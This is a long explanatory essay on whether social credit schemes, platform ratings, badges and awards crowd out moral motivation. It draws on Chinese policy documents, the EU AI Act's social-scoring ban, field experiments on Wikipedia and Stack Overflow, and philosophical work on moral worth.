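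Some Chinese blacklists restrict train travel, but they are not based on a single score. By 2018, 43 city governments had pilot schemes, each with its own rules, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. Most schemes shared records between offices and made limited use of advanced algorithms. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that new national guidelines that year still did not create a universal score. A national social credit law was still only a draft in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The government planned a unified evaluation that April, which the law firm CMS describes as one for companies. In November, IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reported a Chinese legal scholar's warning about what might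 happen if the government integrated AI into the system.

People in China confuse the parts of the system too. In Caixin's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), the columnist Liu Xinhai complains that a professor's video on "credit repair" mixed up public credit records, bank credit reports, court blacklists and the ratings on internet platforms. Two survey respondents who say they support "social credit" may therefore have different things in mind.

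### Blacklists

The courts run the best-known blacklist. Since 2013, the Supreme People's Court has published the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people who refuse to comply with court rulings, to pressure them into complying, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026). People are listed for their conduct, but the listing depends on a court ruling rather than a software assessment of their character.

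Courts have been adding fewer people to the list, which could mean that more people now obey rulings or that courts have become more careful about whom they list. The 2025 guidelines from the central offices of the Communist Party and the government, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, instruct courts to apply the listing procedure strictly. The count of new names is consistent with either explanation, and even if compliance has risen, people may be obeying only because they fear exposure.

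Under a newer blacklist, in force since October 2026, the financial regulator can list people and firms for offences such as obtaining loans by fraud or licences by bribery. A listing lasts three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). The regulator must warn people first and hear their objections, and those who meet certain conditions can apply to leave the list after one year, as Ni (2026) reports in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*. Dong Ximiao, an economist whom Ni quotes, expects the rules to move businesses from not daring to break trust to not wanting to. That would be crowding in, but he offers no evidence that a blacklist has ever had this effect.

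People can also clear many other negative records. Under national rules that the development commission of Chongqing's Yuzhong district (2026) passed on to local offices, people who have corrected their conduct have a right to apply for "credit repair". Authorities then stop publishing and sharing the record. In the laboratory, scores improved conduct when people could protect a good grade, so a way to regain a good grade may be important for anyone who has lost one.

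### Points that may only bring rewards

City and village points schemes, such as those in Rongcheng and Jiakuang Majia, come closer to a moral score. The central government has since limited what these schemes may do to individuals.

Under the 2025 guidelines, local governments may use evaluations of individuals only as a reference for rewarding trustworthy people, and may not base them on private information or information unrelated to credit. Any measure that takes away someone's rights or adds to their duties needs a basis in law or regulation. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* lists 13 kinds of information that public bodies may put in a credit record, including court judgments, contract performance and honours for honesty. They may not add more unless a law or central policy provides otherwise. Donating a television to the village, which earned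 30 points in Jiakuang Majia, does not obviously fit any of the 13. Village schemes may still continue, because the catalogue does not bind organisations outside public administration and the guidelines encourage the use of credit in community governance.

Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people, has written the new approach into a regulation that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The city will grade companies, charities and its own departments from A to D, but it will give individuals only points. Officials may use the points to decide on rewards but never to justify a penalty, according to Chongqing Daily's *《重庆市公共信用评价管理办法》出台* (2026). The city must publish its indicators and methods and answer objections within five working days.

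People in Chongqing will be able to look up their own results or authorise somebody else to do so, whereas stars on a village notice board are visible to everyone. Because results aren't shown to others automatically, the points should affect people's image motivation less. Because benefits aren't deducted, people should also be less likely to feel that accepting a penalty makes bad behaviour acceptable. But a landlord or employer could ask an applicant for permission to see the result, and refusing might look like an admission of a low score. If such requests became common, scores would in effect become public without any change in the rules.

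The rewards are growing. In November 2026 the central government and the central bank published a list of more than 200 rewards, which Wei (2026) describes in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*. Government departments can offer honours, faster service and extra points in a credit evaluation, while airlines, banks and internet platforms can offer easier travel, financial services and membership perks. Because extra points count as a reward, being rewarded for one good act may help someone qualify for more rewards. Residents could then find it hard to say which reward they did a good deed for, and researchers would find it even harder to tell.

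### What researchers have measured

Surveys find that almost 80 percent of people in China support social credit systems. But when Haili Li and Genia Kostka interviewed people about local government schemes, they found a pattern of acceptance without participation, which they describe in their 2022 article, *Accepting but not engaging with it*. Where few people know about the scheme, as in the urban centre of Rongcheng, the score is unlikely to explain either a rise in good conduct or a fall in moral motivation.

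High support may partly reflect what people have heard. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary, Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao ran a survey experiment in 2019 with 750 students at three elite Chinese universities. One group read that the system could punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another read that it could punish a citizen who had criticised the government, and a third read both messages. A control group read neither.

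Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression reduced it by 12 percent, or roughly 0.9 points, while learning about the drunk driver did not increase it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on social credit. Only 2.8 percent portrayed it negatively, and only one sentence in all of them mentioned possible political repression.

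Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the information caused the drop in support. The true size of the drop is less certain, since some students may have been reluctant to criticise the system in a survey, and students at elite universities differ from most residents. Support remained well above the middle of the scale. The experiment measured opinions about a policy, so it cannot show whether students became more or less willing to do good.

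A second survey, of 2,028 internet users across China, is more relevant to image. In it, 62 percent said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. If they meant it, a public score could put real pressure on people. But the friend was hypothetical, and people may be more forgiving of someone whose history they know. People who trusted others less tended to support the system more, because they thought it could make society more trustworthy, so high support is not evidence that the schemes have increased trust.

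Direct evidence on good deeds is even harder to find. Liaoning province explored ways to reward blood donation in 2022, according to International Intrigue's *China’s new social credit rules just dropped*, but that doesn't show whether more people gave. No published study seems to compare volunteering, blood donation or everyday honesty before, during and after a local score with the same conduct in similar places that never had one. The blood drives in Zurich and the United States remain better evidence of how such rewards affect donations than anything from China's scoring pilots.

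### Good conduct and obedience in one score

At least ten local governments in China have written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes, so the same system scores people on both helpfulness and political obedience. In *Digital Dystopia* (2021), the economist Jean Tirole examines what combining the two could do. He calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not suggest that governments have already gone as far as it describes.

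He starts with a score that covers only good conduct. His model adds one quantity to the snow-clearing example: e, the benefit of a good deed to others, which makes the deed worth ve to someone with moral motivation v. With the cost c and the reputation gain Δ as before, and φ as the weight on image, the cutoff for helping, v*, satisfies

v*e − c + φΔ(v*) = 0.

The snow-clearing model is the case where e is 1. Tirole asks whether people help too little or too much from society's point of view. They ignore the benefit to others except as far as they care about it, which makes them help too little. They also count the reputation they gain, although it comes at other people's expense, and this makes them help too much. There is too little help when

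e > φΔ(v*).

Snow-clearing easily meets this condition. Everyone's help is worth more than the effort it takes, so a score that brings out more helpers raises welfare. Tirole mentions birthday greetings to people one hardly knows, by contrast, as a case of excess. Suppose a greeting is worth 0.2 to the recipient and the sender's time and bother amount to 0.3, with v again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only greetings from people with v above 0.5 are then worth sending. If φ is 0.4, exactly these people send one. If a public score raises φ to 0.6, everybody does, and the total bother cancels the total benefit. By this reasoning, a government should score only conduct that matters a good deal to others. But the calculation holds v fixed, so it leaves out crowding out. If the score lowered v, its benefits would shrink.

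Next, Tirole adds a political choice. Obeying the government costs a person θ in discomfort, and only those who both do good and obey receive a good score. Suppose the audience consists of strangers who know nothing about a person except the score, and that the person puts a weight of ν on their opinion. Someone who dislikes obeying does both if

ve − c − θ + ν(v̂₁ − v̂₀) ≥ 0,

where v̂₁ and v̂₀ are the average moral motivation of people with good and bad scores.

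In this example, e, c and ν all equal 1, most people mildly dislike obeying (θ = 0.1), and the rest object so strongly that they never obey. The table compares separate records of the two kinds of conduct with a combined score.

| | Separate records | Combined, no strong objectors | Combined, 20% strong objectors | Combined, 50% strong objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who do good | 50% | 40% | 28% | 15% |
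| People who obey | 0% | 40% | 28% | 15% |
| Average v of people with a bad record or score | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

When kindness and obedience are recorded separately, nobody obeys, because strangers care whether someone is kind, not whether they are obedient. Under a combined score, people must also obey to look kind. Some do, while others stop doing good because good deeds alone no longer earn them a good reputation.

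In the last row, a low score becomes excusable because strangers cannot tell whether a low scorer is selfish or just refused to obey. As more people refuse, the excuse gets better and the pressure on everyone else weakens. Tirole concludes that a combined score works best in a docile society where people mostly deal with strangers. Among friends and neighbours it may achieve nothing, since they already know who is helpful, just as the residents of Jiakuang Majia already knew who had put up the basketball hoop.

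In the table, the share of people doing good falls from 50 percent to as little as 15 percent, even though nobody's moral motivation changes. So if good deeds became rarer after a city added political offences to its score, crowding out would be only one possible explanation.

Mixing political conduct into a score can produce obedience only if people know that political conduct counts. Xu, Kostka and Cao found that state media almost never mention repression, which seems to protect public support. But people who have not heard that criticism lowers their score have no reason to hold back. A government would therefore struggle to hide the political part of a score and also use it to discipline the population.

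Tirole also considers a score that falls when someone associates with dissidents. Well-behaved citizens then drop friends who might lower their scores, and others obey for fear of losing their friends. He compares the damage to that in East Germany, where people cut valuable ties under much cruder surveillance. Such a score would directly discourage kindness to particular people, whatever the motives of those who stopped being kind to them.

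### European rewards and the EU ban

European cities have tried gentler versions. Vienna tested an app, Kultur-Token, that gave people free entry to cultural venues for walking, cycling or taking public transport. In 2022, Bologna announced a "Smart Citizen Wallet" that would give residents points for conduct such as recycling and using public transport. Italy's data protection authority opened inquiries into that plan and into a scheme in Fidenza that scored public housing tenants.

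The two green schemes were voluntary and did not judge a person's whole character, so they are closer to the gift cards at blood drives than to Rongcheng's grades. Such an app can record how far someone cycled, but not whether they did it for the climate, a concert ticket or the good weather.

The EU's AI Act bans some social scoring by governments and companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one where the data originated, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

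The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban the same month. The guidelines do not bind courts, but under them, favouring some people can amount to treating others unfavourably, so a city could not necessarily avoid the ban by describing every penalty as a missed reward.

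If a European city used machine learning to score residents' conduct and moved people who had ignored traffic signals down the waiting list for housing, it would almost certainly break the EU AI Act. Housing is unrelated to traffic signals, and the penalty would probably be disproportionate. A clerk with a printed rulebook could do much the same thing without breaking the Act, which also does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people. Rongcheng's rulebook might therefore fall outside the ban, while Hangzhou's undisclosed model would be more likely to fall within it.

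The ban protects people from unfair treatment, but a score with fair and proportionate consequences could be legal and still lead people to help others for points rather than out of moral motivation.

### Vietnam's abandoned ranking

Vietnam came close to introducing a national citizen score. In December 2025, its Ministry of Public Security was collecting comments on a draft resolution that would have given people points for what they did through VNeID, the government's digital identity app. SGGP's *Ministry introduces draft resolution on developing digital citizens* lists some of the point values.

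| Act | Points |
|---|---|
| Completing the whole VNeID profile | 100 |
| Commenting on a draft law, each time | 10 |
| Completing an administrative procedure online | 7 |
| Contacting a member of the National Assembly | 5 |
| Submitting a petition that the authorities resolve | 5 |

People with 100 points would have become "basic" digital citizens, and those with 350 would have become "active" ones and received larger discounts on taxes and fees. The ministry promised not to use the score for penalties. Most of the acts that would have earned points have little to do with morality, but people may take part in lawmaking out of duty. Someone with a complete profile could have reached the top tier by posting 25 comments on draft laws, whatever the comments said. This would have given people a reason to comment on laws they had not read, and made it harder for officials to tell which commenters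 cared about the laws.

In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Points*, the researcher Dien Nguyen An Luong argued that the score was mainly a way to draw people's digital lives onto a platform run by the security apparatus. He also objected that, unlike a single reward for a single act, the plan would track participation over time and turn it into a status. Even without penalties, people who lacked the skills to use the app or did not trust it would have fallen behind.

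The government dropped the ranking from the final resolution in July 2026, according to The Vietnamese's *Việt Nam Drops ‘Citizen Ranking’ in New 2026 Digital Citizen Resolution* (2026). It kept the financial incentives. People who add five kinds of personal information to the app and complete eligible procedures online can get free identity card renewal, half off the car registration fee and free motorcycle registration. These offers run from 15 August 2026 to 28 February 2027, according to VGP's *October 15 designated as National Digital Citizen Day* (2026). They reward paperwork, which few people do out of moral conviction, so they have much less moral motivation to crowd out than points for commenting on laws would have had.

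## Ratings, badges and awards on online platforms

Vietnam's plan would have scored what people did on a government app. Online marketplaces and volunteer websites have scored their users for much longer, and they keep detailed records of what those users do.

A seller's rating on eBay is close to a moral score because software calculates it from a record of how honestly the seller has treated people. But customers do the judging, without AI, and sellers have good business reasons to be honest. Editing Wikipedia without pay is closer to a good deed, though for many people it is also a hobby. Courtesy to customers and work on an encyclopedia are therefore imperfect stand-ins for moral conduct, and nearly all the studies measured behaviour rather than motives.

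### Why strangers trade

On eBay, the buyer pays before the seller ships the goods, so a dishonest seller can keep the money and send something worthless. In a close-knit town, people would hear about it. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) explain in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* that ratings give strangers similar information. A seller who cheats one buyer may therefore lose future customers.

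In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) built a small version of this market in a laboratory in Cologne, where 192 students traded for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item. The seller received the money and then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100 percent. Full quality cost the seller 100 units, so a seller who received 150 could keep 50 by delivering a perfect item or all 150 by delivering a worthless one. Buyers could see the seller's past ratings before they bid.

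Quality fell sharply towards zero in the last rounds, when a good rating was about to become useless. Much of the earlier good conduct had evidently been aimed at securing future sales. There was no unrated group for comparison, so the drop does not show that the ratings had crowded out honesty. Prices also fell at the end, and sellers generally delivered better quality to buyers who paid more.

Moral motivation may have been too weak to begin with. *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) describes other experiments in which sellers' own motivation to be trustworthy was not enough to sustain trade without a feedback system.

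### Revenge ratings

A rating can only reward good conduct if customers report bad conduct. Until 2007, eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could see a complaint and retaliate with a negative rating of the buyer. Bolton and colleagues looked for signs of such retaliation in about 700,000 sales from seven countries.

Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70 percent of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 percent of sales, but both did in 64 percent. Their ratings also tended to match, with a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. The seller rated second in more than 85 percent of the sales where both left a negative rating. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, but took about three days if it was positive. Sales that went badly for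 both sides could explain some of the matching, but not why it depended so much on who rated first.

Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 percent of sales. Many unhappy buyers therefore probably didn't report their dissatisfaction.

One remedy is to hide both ratings until each side has submitted one. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, did this in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. eBay instead let buyers add a more detailed rating that sellers could not retaliate against. In the Cologne experiment, adding the detailed rating increased the total gains from trade by 27 percent, and sellers delivered better quality. Hiding the ratings increased the gains by 16 percent, though that increase could be due to chance.

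A moral score that relied on neighbours' reports would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because neighbours can retaliate in many other ways. Keeping the reports secret would protect the people who made them, but it would also make false reports harder for residents to challenge.

### Why ratings rise

Customers may also hold back criticism out of kindness. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry in *Reputation Inflation*. Employers rate workers from one to five stars on six aspects of their work. Skills and quality of work make up 40 percent of the rating. The rest covers availability, keeping to the schedule, communication and cooperation, which are a little closer to moral conduct.

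The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent. Workers may have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. They trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later comments. They estimated that more than half of the increase over six years was inflation. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

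For a time, the website also asked employers for a private opinion that it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15 percent said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire the worker, 28 percent publicly gave at least four stars. Over the following months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

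After ten months, the website started publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that made it hard for workers to tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings immediately began to rise, though the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear revenge, so they probably gave higher ratings to avoid damaging workers' prospects. Once most workers have five stars, a four looks bad, so an employer with a minor complaint gives a five, which makes a four look even worse.

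The raters' decency therefore seems to make the score less accurate. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data. If a city let neighbours rate one another and attached more valuable benefits to the ratings, it should expect higher ratings whether or not anyone's conduct had improved. Software that counts traffic offences doesn't inflate scores out of sympathy, but it also can't take into account how a penalty will affect someone.

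Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type more than 95 percent of the time. That result depends on their assumptions about when buyers leave ratings. It also comes from eBay, where buyers and sellers may have less personal contact than employers and the people they hire.

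### Awards for Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid and mostly use pseudonyms, so awards can rarely help their careers, which makes the site a fairly clean place to test the effect of recognition. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) randomly chose editors from the most productive 1 percent and gave them "barnstars", awards that editors give one another as thanks. Recipients became 60 percent more productive than similar editors who did not get one, and were six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other people.

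Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested how recognition affects newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Each month, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers, then randomly chose 150 of the remaining new editors for an award called "Edelweiss with Star". Winners got a message and a small picture on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list. Senior editors backed the award. The announcement did not mention the random draw, so winners had reason to think they had earned it. The table shows the share of newcomers who made at least one edit in each period.

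| Period after the award | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The study followed 4,007 people, and the gaps in the first four quarters are unlikely to be due to chance. Some winners came back to say thank you, but a gap of five percentage points remained in the first month when Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and to editors' own pages.

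Award winners also did more of the work that few readers notice. In the first month, 19 percent of them took part in discussion pages, compared with 13 percent of the others, and 8 percent helped to organise the project, against 6 percent. Winners had not been asked to do any of this. Gallus suggests that they had begun to see themselves as members of the community, which would be a form of crowding in. Only 6 percent displayed the award on their personal page, so showing off probably does not explain much of the effect, although some people may have been too modest to display it.

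The lasting effect may have come partly from other people's reactions. An editor who returns after an award meets more experienced editors, who may offer help or further praise. Some winners also received higher awards within the first six months. The experiment therefore shows that a small honour can lead to a lasting effect, but not that the honour itself strengthened anyone's motives for a year.

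### Chasing a badge

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, publishes exact targets for many of its badges. The Civic Duty badge goes to anyone who votes 300 times on the quality of questions or answers. The Electorate badge requires 600 votes on questions, which must make up a reasonable share of all the person's votes.

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled the effect of such targets. Each person has a preferred mix of activities, p, including time away from the website, and chooses an actual mix, x. Moving away from the preferred mix has a cost, which is the sum of the squared differences between x and p. With only two activities, voting on questions and everything else, the best share of voting is

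x = p + θ(U₁ − U₂)/4.

Here p is the share of their actions a person prefers to spend on voting, θ is the chance that they stay on the website for another step, and U₁ − U₂ is how much better off they would be after one more vote than after doing something else. This difference grows as the badge gets closer and disappears once they have it. Suppose p is 10 percent and θ is close to 1. When the difference is 0.4, the person spends about 20 percent of their actions on voting, and they go back to 10 percent after getting the badge.

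The model keeps users' preferences, p, fixed, so a badge redirects their effort without changing what they want to do. Crowding out would appear as a drop in effort below its original level after the badge.

In Stack Overflow's records from 2008 to 2010, users voted more in the weeks before earning a badge, then almost immediately returned to near their usual level. As they approached the Electorate badge, they also cast fewer votes on answers, which did not count towards the 600 votes it required. The badge had apparently shifted some of their effort from one useful task to another.

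*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) later showed that part of the rise was a statistical illusion. Someone who ignores badges might cast one vote and nine votes on alternate days. Nine tenths of this person's votes fall on busy days, so the 600th vote, which earns the badge, probably does too. The average number of votes on the day of the badge would be 8.2, compared with a daily average of five. Lining up everyone's records by the day they earned the badge therefore produces a peak on that day even if nobody was trying to earn it.

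Hoernle and colleagues allowed for this effect when they analysed 6,916 people who had earned the Electorate badge. The badge clearly increased voting before the award for only about 20 percent of them, and made no noticeable difference to more than 40 percent. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also found that different types of user responded differently to badges. In a survey of 70 active users, only 24 percent chose badges as one of their reasons for contributing.

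Most people who did chase the badge nearly stopped voting once they had it. This looks more like crowding out than the return to normal in the earlier study. But the researchers examined only the five weeks before and after the award, so some people may have been chasing the badge for that whole first period and may never have voted much before it. The model also did not allow for a badge reducing voting before the award or increasing it afterwards. These people may have nearly stopped simply because they had voted mainly for the badge.

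### When GitHub removed its streaks

GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, used to show how many days in a row each person had contributed. It removed these counts without warning on 19 May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 programmers before and after the change.

Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4 percent of those that started in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 percent of those that started a year later. Within streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution fell from 36 to 32 percent, which suggests that some programmers had been doing the minimum to keep the counter going. Moldon and colleagues doubt that this work was very useful, though they did not measure its quality.

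Programmers also did slightly less of their work at weekends. This could be good for them, but an operator who counted only active days would mistake it for a loss of commitment.

Among programmers who had publicly taken up a challenge to code for 100 days in a row, many gave up when GitHub's counter disappeared. Others carried on without it but stopped almost exactly at 100 days, so they were still working towards a number.

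The study has no data from before GitHub introduced the counters, so it cannot show whether people ended up contributing less than they would have without the counters. The hospital study of hand-washing had an earlier baseline, so it is better evidence on that question. GitHub also kept a coloured calendar of each person's activity, so the change removed only part of the display.

### Recognition and targets

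The Wikipedia award seems to have supported motivation, while the badges and streaks mostly redirected effort. They differed in several ways.

| | Newcomer award | Badge | Streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people plan for it? | Hardly, most had not heard of it | Yes | Yes |
| What seemed to earn it | First contributions in general | A fixed number of votes | Activity every day |
| Where it came from | Other editors | Software | Software |
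| When it ended | No clear end | When the person reached the target | When the person missed a day |

Surprise may matter because people who did not expect an award cannot have worked in order to get it, so they have no reason to doubt their motives afterwards. The source may also matter. Newcomers can learn from experienced editors' praise that their work is useful, whereas a counter that resets to zero after a day off is more likely to feel controlling.

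But surprise does not guarantee that a reward will work. In the American blood donation experiment, a surprise gift card seemed to make people less likely to donate again. Rewards can also work when people expect them. Gallus cites a study by Lacetera and Macis in which the prospect of a medal encouraged people to give blood, provided they would receive it in public. Restivo and van de Rijt warned in 2014 that awards could put off editors who were not yet part of the community, but this did not happen to Gallus's newcomers.

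None of these experiments varied surprise, source and target separately, so it is unclear which of them explains the difference in results. The methods also differed, since Gallus assigned awards at random, while people earned badges through their own activity.

Most moral scores look more like badges than like the Wikipedia award. When the rules are public, as in Rongcheng, someone just short of an A might volunteer intensively and then stop, or give up an unscored good deed for a scored one. Hangzhou's secret formula makes planning harder, but a continuous score cannot be much of a surprise. An occasional letter of thanks from people who know the recipient's work would be closer to what Gallus tested. The letters would have to remain occasional, because awards lose their value if everyone gets them, and people who expect one can start working towards it.

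### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes another way a number might change people's motives. Nguyen tells of two friends on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits, and who cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than music or company. Nguyen calls this value capture. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and start using the simpler version to make their decisions.

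Numbers have an advantage because they are clear, both in people's own thinking and when people have to justify themselves to others. It is easier to defend 40 hours of volunteering than a habit of being patient with one's relatives. Nguyen objects that people hand over the work of deciding what their values mean, stop adjusting those values in light of experience, and end up with values "off the rack". In an interview that Daily Nous quotes in *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen includes people whose values are still developing, which would cover children who grow up with a moral score.

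Value capture differs from ordinary crowding out, in which a villager may end up helping only for the cooking oil. A captured villager may sincerely want to be good but has come to think that being good means having a high score. She might keep earning points even if they brought no benefits and nobody else could see them, so a researcher who took away the rewards and the audience could mistake her devotion to the score for moral motivation. The researcher could tell the two apart only by looking at good deeds that earned no points.

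Evidence from the platforms gives the idea some support. Programmers who made one small contribution to save a streak cared more about the streak than about improving the software, and those who stopped at exactly 100 days had made the number their goal. But a long streak could also impress employers, and people who join a 100-day challenge choose the number knowingly. Many programmers also dropped their streaks soon after the counter disappeared, which suggests they had been responding to the display and had not made daily coding one of their values.

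Other results count against it. More than 40 percent of the people who earned the Electorate badge showed no sign of having worked for it. Employers who gave four stars to someone they would never rehire had not confused the rating with their real opinion. Wikipedia's award winners took on a wider range of work, whereas editors captured by the award should have narrowed their work to whatever they thought had earned it.

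None of these studies asked people what they valued before and after they started receiving scores, so they cannot rule out value capture. They also involved websites, which people can leave more easily than residents can leave a city's scoring system. The scores on those websites described only a small part of what people did. People would be much more tempted to replace their own idea of goodness with a score presented as a measure of good conduct in general than with a count of votes.

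## Whether the motive matters if conduct improves

Suppose a town's moral score leads more people to give blood, drive carefully and help at the food bank, although some of them now do it for the points. Patients still get blood and hungry people still get meals, so why should the helpers' reasons matter? Experiments alone cannot answer this. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several answers, mostly without AI-run scores in mind, and some of these rest on claims that experiments can test.

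### Credit for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant held that the act has no moral worth. *Of Moral Conduct* (2023) gives the example of someone who pays a debt purely from fear of reprisal. A Chinese debtor who pays only to stay off the courts' blacklist acts from the same motive.

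A creditor gets the money whatever the debtor's motive. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, holds that one can judge how desirable an act is entirely by its consequences and still judge the credit it earns partly by its motive. A donor who wants to make people happier deserves more praise than one who gives for tax reasons, even if both gifts do equal good.

If an act earns moral credit only when someone does it for the right reasons, a score that replaces those reasons with points reduces the number of acts that earn credit. In the imaginary town that rewarded charity donors, ten fewer donations earned moral credit, even though the total number of donations rose. But this loss is a reason against the reward only if moral credit is worth more than the help the charity would lose without the reward, which is hard to accept. A town would have its priorities badly wrong if it kept people hungry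 so that volunteers could earn moral credit for feeding them.

Kant thought that credit requires acting from duty. Arpaly and the philosopher Julia Markovits defend the modern view that it requires acting for the reasons that make the act right. Their standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a person. Similarly, a villager who clears a path because an elderly neighbour cannot get out deserves credit even without thinking about duty.

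### When someone has both motives

Most residents with a score would probably have mixed motives. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, considers a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career. She would volunteer for either reason alone.

Giving credit in every such case seems too generous. Suppose the politician learns that the press will call her a hypocrite for going to the food bank, because her own welfare cuts drove people there. If she then stays at home, her good deed had depended on kindness happening to serve her ambition. But never giving any credit seems too harsh, since someone who helps a friend move house because she promised to, and also because she enjoys it, would get none.

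Fearnley proposes asking how robust the moral motive is. The politician deserves credit if that motive would lead her to volunteer in a range of normal circumstances, including some where volunteering would hurt her career. The wider the range, the more credit she deserves. Some philosophers object that this means judging a person's character instead of the act. Fearnley replies that she is measuring the strength of a single motive, which may be strong on a given day even in a person of poor character.

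This test is tougher than most crowding-out experiments, in which researchers take a reward away and see who still helps. Fearnley would also want to know who would help if they would lose points for it, as a driver might for stopping illegally to assist someone who has collapsed.

On her account, adding points to a good deed takes no moral credit from people whose moral motive stays as strong as before. Newcomers who help only for the points earn no moral credit, so a smaller share of good deeds earns it, but nobody has lost any. The argument from moral worth therefore counts against a score only if the score crowds out moral motivation.

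### Beyond the reach of the score

Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably lead to right actions. A shopkeeper who charged fair prices for profit would still earn no moral credit, because his reason for charging them would have nothing to do with their fairness. A perfect moral scoring system would likewise make self-interest reliably lead to right actions. The objection that actions done for the score lack moral worth would still stand, but the system would satisfy anyone who cared only about conduct.

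Even if only conduct matters, motive still affects it because no real score is perfect. People who act well for points have no reason to continue when the score does not measure their conduct, while people who care about others do. Plato made a similar point with the Ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible and so shows how he behaves when he cannot be caught.

How much crowding out matters depends on how much conduct the score covers. Suppose people act well on half of 100 equally important occasions, and a score raises the rate to 70 percent on the occasions it records. If it records 60, it adds 12 good deeds, and good conduct on the other 40 would have to fall from 50 to 20 percent to cancel the gain. If it records only 20, it adds four good deeds, and a fall from 50 to 45 percent on the other 80 would cancel them. A score that covers few occasions could therefore do more harm than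 good even if crowding out is mild.

Moral motivation is not very reliable either, as the low rates of hand-washing in hospitals without monitoring suggest. Scoring should be compared with how ordinary people behave without it, and it may well improve the conduct it records.

Moral motivation has a clearer advantage when the rules are wrong. A score in Huckleberry Finn's town would have deducted points for helping Jim escape slavery, and a boy who cared only about points would have turned him in. People's convictions can be just as wrong as a rulebook, but they tend to differ from one another, so somebody is likely to object. An error in a city's scoring software affects everyone at once, and people who act only for points have no reason to resist it.

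### What people want to be like

Lawyers and economists usually worry that crowding out will make an incentive backfire. In *Why Motives Matter* (Yale Law Journal), Atiq argues that losing a good motive can be bad in itself, even when the incentive improves conduct.

The argument starts from people's preferences about their own desires. Someone may want to help others and also want to have that desire. Atiq thinks most people would recoil from a life without kindness or a sense of duty, even after careful thought. They value these motives partly because having them makes life richer. They also think that if other people's welfare is good, caring about it for its own sake is the right response. Incentives draw attention away from such reasons, often so gradually that people don't notice, and so people may become someone they would never have chosen to be.

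Motive seems to matter even when conduct improves. Few parents would be happy to hear that their child was kind only when someone was keeping score. But people can also want help living up to their values. Someone who has meant to give blood for years might welcome a score that finally prompts them to do it, and might like the person they become.

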